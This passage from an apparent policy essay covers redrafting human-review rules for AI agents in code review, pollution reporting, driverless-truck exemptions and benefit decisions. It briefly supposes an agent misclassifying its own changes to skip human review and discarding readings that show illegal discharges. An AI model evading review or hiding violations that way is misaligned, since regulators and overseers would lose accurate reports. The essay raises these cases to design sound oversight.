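| Human default | A knowledgeable person other than the author, but only for manual reviews | A knowledgeable person who neither wrote nor requested the code, unless the company has an approved automated reviewer |
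| Evidence | No set detection rate | The automated reviewer catches all 60 flaws that an outside assessor plants for each main kind of attack, including flaws typical of the agent that writes the code |
| Reserved decisions | Management approves manually reviewed changes | A person reviews changes to logins, encryption, card data and the review system, and decides whether to override a warning |
| Reporting | Evidence of reviews, for the assessor | Detection rate, overridden warnings, and flaws found after release |
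| Expiry | None | Approval ends after a year, or when the company changes the model that writes or reviews the code |
| Impossible compliance? | No, because automated review is an option | No |
| Empty compliance? | Yes: tired reviewers, hurried managers or an untested automated reviewer | Less likely, though a person can still rush the reserved changes |
| Missing addressee? | Partly: the company answers, but the author is unclear | No |

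If the reviewer caught all 60 planted flaws, the assessor could be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least about 95% of similar flaws. The standard names five main kinds of attack, including attacks on access controls and on a program's business logic, so the assessor would need 300 planted flaws, 60 for each kind. A small company could hardly afford to create that many, but the council could maintain a secret shared collection.

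If 20 of the 400 daily changes fall on the reserved list and each takes half an hour to review, people would spend ten hours a day on them. Two reviewers could share that work without reviewing code all day. People should define the reserved parts of the program in advance, because an agent that classified its own changes could misclassify one and let it skip human review.

Even then, a harmless-looking change elsewhere might write card numbers to a log file, so reviewers should also read a small random sample of the other changes.

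### An officer's certificate for agents' work

Factories and sewage works that discharge into American rivers must report what they release. Under Environmental Protection Agency regulations, a responsible corporate officer or an authorised representative signs a certificate with each report. The signer certifies that the company's system is designed to ensure that "qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate the information", and that the report is true to the best of their knowledge, after asking those who manage the system or gathered the information. The signer does not claim to have checked every reading.

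This is already a certificate about a process, which makes it better suited to large amounts of data than a promise to have read everything. But it assumes qualified people throughout. Suppose an agent takes a reading every 15 minutes, discards those it attributes to faulty sensors, and writes the monthly report. An officer could not honestly certify that qualified personnel had evaluated the information.

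Changing "qualified personnel" to "qualified personnel or systems" would make the certificate true but much less useful. In a 30-day month the agent takes 2,880 readings. If illegal pollution lasts an hour, it affects four of them, and the agent might discard all four as a sensor fault. A random check of 60 readings has only about an 8% chance of including any of the four. Someone who examined every discarded reading would see all four, and if there were 30 discarded readings a month, examining them at five minutes each would take two and a half hours.

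| | Current certificate | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Implied | The regulator must learn of every illegal discharge |
| Responsible entity | The permit holder, with an officer or representative who signs | The same; the company answers for the agent's errors and the signer for false statements about the checks |
| Human default | Qualified people gather and evaluate the information | The same, unless the company uses an approved agent |
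| Evidence | The signer's inquiries | For three months, people evaluate the same readings independently; the agent also has to identify past violations and sensor faults from other plants |
| Reserved decisions | Not addressed | A qualified person decides whether to discard a reading |
| What the signer states | A suitable system exists, and the report is true as far as the signer knows | An agent prepared the report; a named person examined every discarded reading and compared a stated number of other entries with the sensor records, with stated results; the signer knows of no undisclosed error |
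| Reporting | The discharge report | The same, plus the number of discarded readings and the reasons |
| Expiry | None | Approval of the agent ends after two years, or after a significant update |
| Impossible compliance? | Yes, if only software evaluates the readings | No |
| Empty compliance? | Yes, if the signer asks a few routine questions | Less likely, because an inspector can verify the stated checks |
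| Missing addressee? | No | No |

The redraft gives the signer a statement they can honestly make. An inspector can also check it, since the sensor records would show whether the agent discarded 30 readings or 300. The past violations in the evidence clause matter because a well-run plant may go three months without breaking its limits. An agent could then agree with the human evaluators every day without ever evaluating a reading that shows a violation, which is the kind that matters most.

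The new certificate makes a false statement easier to prove, so company lawyers may object that it exposes the signer to more liability. But the signer is safer than before if the checks took place and the agent still made a mistake.

### An exemption route that leads to a new rule

A company with a new kind of device will still need an exemption if the regulator does not yet have a test for it. The exemption route below builds on American practice.

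| Feature | Already tried | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision deadline | 180 days for trucking exemptions, with no penalty for missing it | The agency lists missing evidence within 30 days; after a missed deadline, a court can order a decision but not an approval |
| Class-wide grants | Other companies can use Aurora's beacon exemption | Later users repay part of the first applicant's testing costs |
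| Staged scale | NHTSA can expand Zoox's operating terms by letter | The exemption sets the stages, and the evidence for each, in advance |
| Public data | The government publishes lists of exemptions and reasons for refusals | Companies publish their use, failures and accidents in a common format |
| Duty to amend | Agencies sometimes turn an exemption into a rule voluntarily | After one renewal or a third application about the same requirement, the agency must propose an amendment within a year or explain why not |

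Allowing a court to order a decision would avoid the main danger in the SANDBOX Act, which treats an agency's silence as no objection. The 30-day list matters more in practice, because an applicant who learns early that a study is missing can start work on it.

The U.S. Code's *Waivers, exemptions, and pilot programs* already allows the Transportation Department to exempt a "class of persons" from a trucking rule. A class-wide exemption saves the second company a long application, but it also lets that company benefit from evidence that the first one paid for, so companies might wait for a rival to apply. Sharing the cost of that evidence would reduce the problem.

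The stages should depend on the evidence each fleet can provide. Aurora told FMCSA that it expected to have more than 200 driverless-capable trucks by the end of 2026 and perhaps thousands within five years. At the rate of beacon use in Aurora's first waiver report, 200 trucks each driving 100,000 miles in a year would use their beacons for only about 400 hours, far too little to measure a crash rate. A first stage of 200 trucks could show whether the beacons start reliably, but FMCSA would need trials with drivers before it could sensibly allow thousands.

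The same statute requires FMCSA to give Congress lists of its waivers, exemptions and pilot programmes. According to the copy on OpenJurist, the department must also publish the names of those it refuses and its reasons. These lists record decisions, but anyone judging whether a substitute works needs to know how often it failed and how long it was in use.

Agencies sometimes amend a rule after granting exemptions from it. Charles Machine Works had a five-year exemption from a ban on certain gravity-fed and siphon-fed fuel systems in trucks. In January 2026 FMCSA asked for comments on renewing it. A month later the agency amended the rule, and then withdrew the renewal notice because the company no longer needed an exemption. Truckers with insulin-treated diabetes waited longer. FMCSA began granting them individual exemptions in 2003 but did not change the general rule until 2018.

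Repeated exemptions don't always mean a rule is wrong. FMCSA's medical exemptions allowed 545 people to start or resume interstate driving in fiscal year 2023, and an official may have good reason to look at each driver's medical file. The agency should therefore be free to explain why it prefers individual decisions.

The triangle rule would already have triggered the proposed duty. FMCSA has renewed Aurora's waiver three times and received applications for two substitutes. The agency is working on rules for automated trucks, but Lockridge (2026) points out in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the Transportation Department's September strategy changes no regulation by itself. The AMERICA DRIVES Act would set a deadline of 30 September 2027 for adapting the trucking regulations to automated vehicles.

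### Experiments and expiry dates

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás compares two kinds of temporary law. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Experimental legislation applies a new rule to some people or places for a limited time, so that legislators can compare its results with those of the old rule. Ranchordás thinks both can help when technology changes quickly and legislators know little about its effects.

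An exemption is usually a poor experiment because the company that wants it chooses where to use the new product. A benefits agency with 40 offices that wants an agent to approve simple claims could run a better one. It could pick 20 offices at random, let the agent work there for a year, and have independent reviewers check a sample of decisions from all 40. The trial would treat claimants in different towns differently, which raises a legal question about equality. That difference is easier to justify if the trial is short, the draw is objective, and claimants have a right to human review.

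Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, the British Parliament passed a temporary anti-terrorism act, which it kept renewing or replacing until it passed a permanent one in 2000. In September 2020 the House of Commons renewed the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act after a debate of about 90 minutes, and members could only accept or reject them as a whole.

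Starting in 1976, about three dozen American states passed sunset laws, under which agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. Roughly a dozen states later repealed or suspended these laws, largely because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas still has a commission with its own staff for the reviews, and has abolished dozens of agencies. Staff and time for the review seem to matter at least as much as the expiry date.

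Aurora's beacon waiver shows how an expiry date can lose its effect. In both *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025) and *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2026), FMCSA promised to reissue the three-month waiver by default. Counting the terms that began in April and July, the waiver lasted a full year. FMCSA did collect reports, so it had some information when it renewed the waiver.

An expiry clause should therefore require a published evaluation from someone who does not work for the company. It should also set a consequence for missing the deadline that a regulator would be willing to impose. If 3,000 driverless trucks rely on beacons instead of triangles, FMCSA is unlikely to take them all off the road because a report is late. It would be more likely to stop the companies from adding trucks until the report is published. Only the permission to use beacons should expire, because if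 the whole rule expired, human drivers would no longer have to put out triangles.

### Who is able to judge the substitute

Regulators may lack the skill to judge a substitute. NHTSA has regulated cars for more than half a century, yet it is still preparing to ask the public how to assess driving software, according to an agenda entry published by the Office of Management and Budget. An agency that oversees benefits or banking may have nobody who can evaluate an AI agent.

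An agency that can't judge the evidence can refuse the exemption and keep the human requirement in place. This limits the damage, but it can still hurt the applicant and anyone who would have benefited from a better machine. A legislature should therefore fund expertise when it creates the exemption route. It could also let the agency hire an outside laboratory and charge the applicant. The agency should choose the laboratory itself. In the payment-card system, companies usually choose and pay their own assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient.

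Incumbents may also shape the test. Aurora proposed amber beacons high on each side of the cab, with a brightness set by an existing engineering standard. That specification suits Aurora and may exclude a rival's LED sign. Competition can also distort the test in the other direction, because members of the truckers' association OOIDA have a reason to want a test that driverless trucks fail. OOIDA told FMCSA in January not to grant special exemptions to speed up an unproven technology, according to Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles the driving force behind warning device study* (2026).

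Both kinds of influence are easier to spot if the test is based on what approaching motorists can see. If a company wants to exclude curves, or a trade association wants trials in heavy snow, other people can ask whether trucks stop in those conditions. Publishing the raw data would help more than another round of public comments, because outsiders could repeat the analysis.

### What is hard to take back

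Open wording moves power from legislatures to agencies and courts. A legislature that requires "ample warning" leaves an agency to choose the distance, and a court may later decide whether the agency chose lawfully. Legislators can't set every number, but they can make the most important choices themselves. The EU treaties make a similar division by allowing the European Commission to change only the "non-essential elements" of legislation without a new act.

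Under the seven-clause pattern, the legislature should write the purpose, name the responsible entity and list the reserved decisions. The agency can then set test scores and approve devices. If an agency could shorten the list of reserved decisions, a benefits claimant might lose a hearing before a human through a technical notice that few people read.

Human control is also hard to restore once it is gone. A company that dismisses its code reviewers cannot replace them in a week, and after a few years there may be fewer people to hire. The human default would still be in the rulebook, but nobody could carry it out. The pressure to renew would be very strong even if the evaluation was bad.

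One remedy is for people to keep doing a small share of the work without AI. If staff decided 5% of an agency's cases independently, the agency would keep some trained people and could compare their decisions with the AI agent's. Those staff would cost money, and there would be too few of them to take over all the work in an emergency. Where people might suddenly have to do all the work again, the responsible entity should show that its current staff could manage, for instance by switching the AI agent off for a day each year.

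That remedy does not suit driverless trucks, which have no spare person aboard. Limiting fleet size at each stage is better protection there, because a regulator can more easily order 200 trucks off the road than 5,000.

### Where a plain human requirement is better

Some rules should require a person. The clearest cases are those where people are entitled to human judgement itself, as in a jury trial. Requiring a person is also better when nobody could convincingly test the substitute. For example, a decision to stop someone's disability benefit can involve disputed facts and moral judgement, the claimant may suffer badly before an appeal succeeds, and reviewers may disagree about the right answer. An evidence clause for such decisions would look rigorous but do little to settle whether the substitute was good enough.

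If a person can do the whole task properly in a few hours, as when a lawyer checks the citations in a brief, there is little to gain from a test, annual reports and an expiry date. The full pattern makes sense for tasks that agents perform in large numbers, but it would mostly add paperwork to a rule that affects a dozen documents a year.

A plain human requirement still needs protection against empty compliance. "An officer shall review each refusal" would allow a review of one second. A better version for the disability benefit would be:

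"Before the agency stops a benefit, an officer must read the claimant's evidence, offer the claimant a conversation, and decide. The officer must be free to disagree with any software. The agency may not assign an officer more than eight such decisions a day."

At eight decisions a day, the officer has up to an hour for each. The limit also stops the agency from using faster software to end benefits on a scale its staff could never have managed. To end more benefits, the agency has to hire more officers or ask the legislature to raise the limit.
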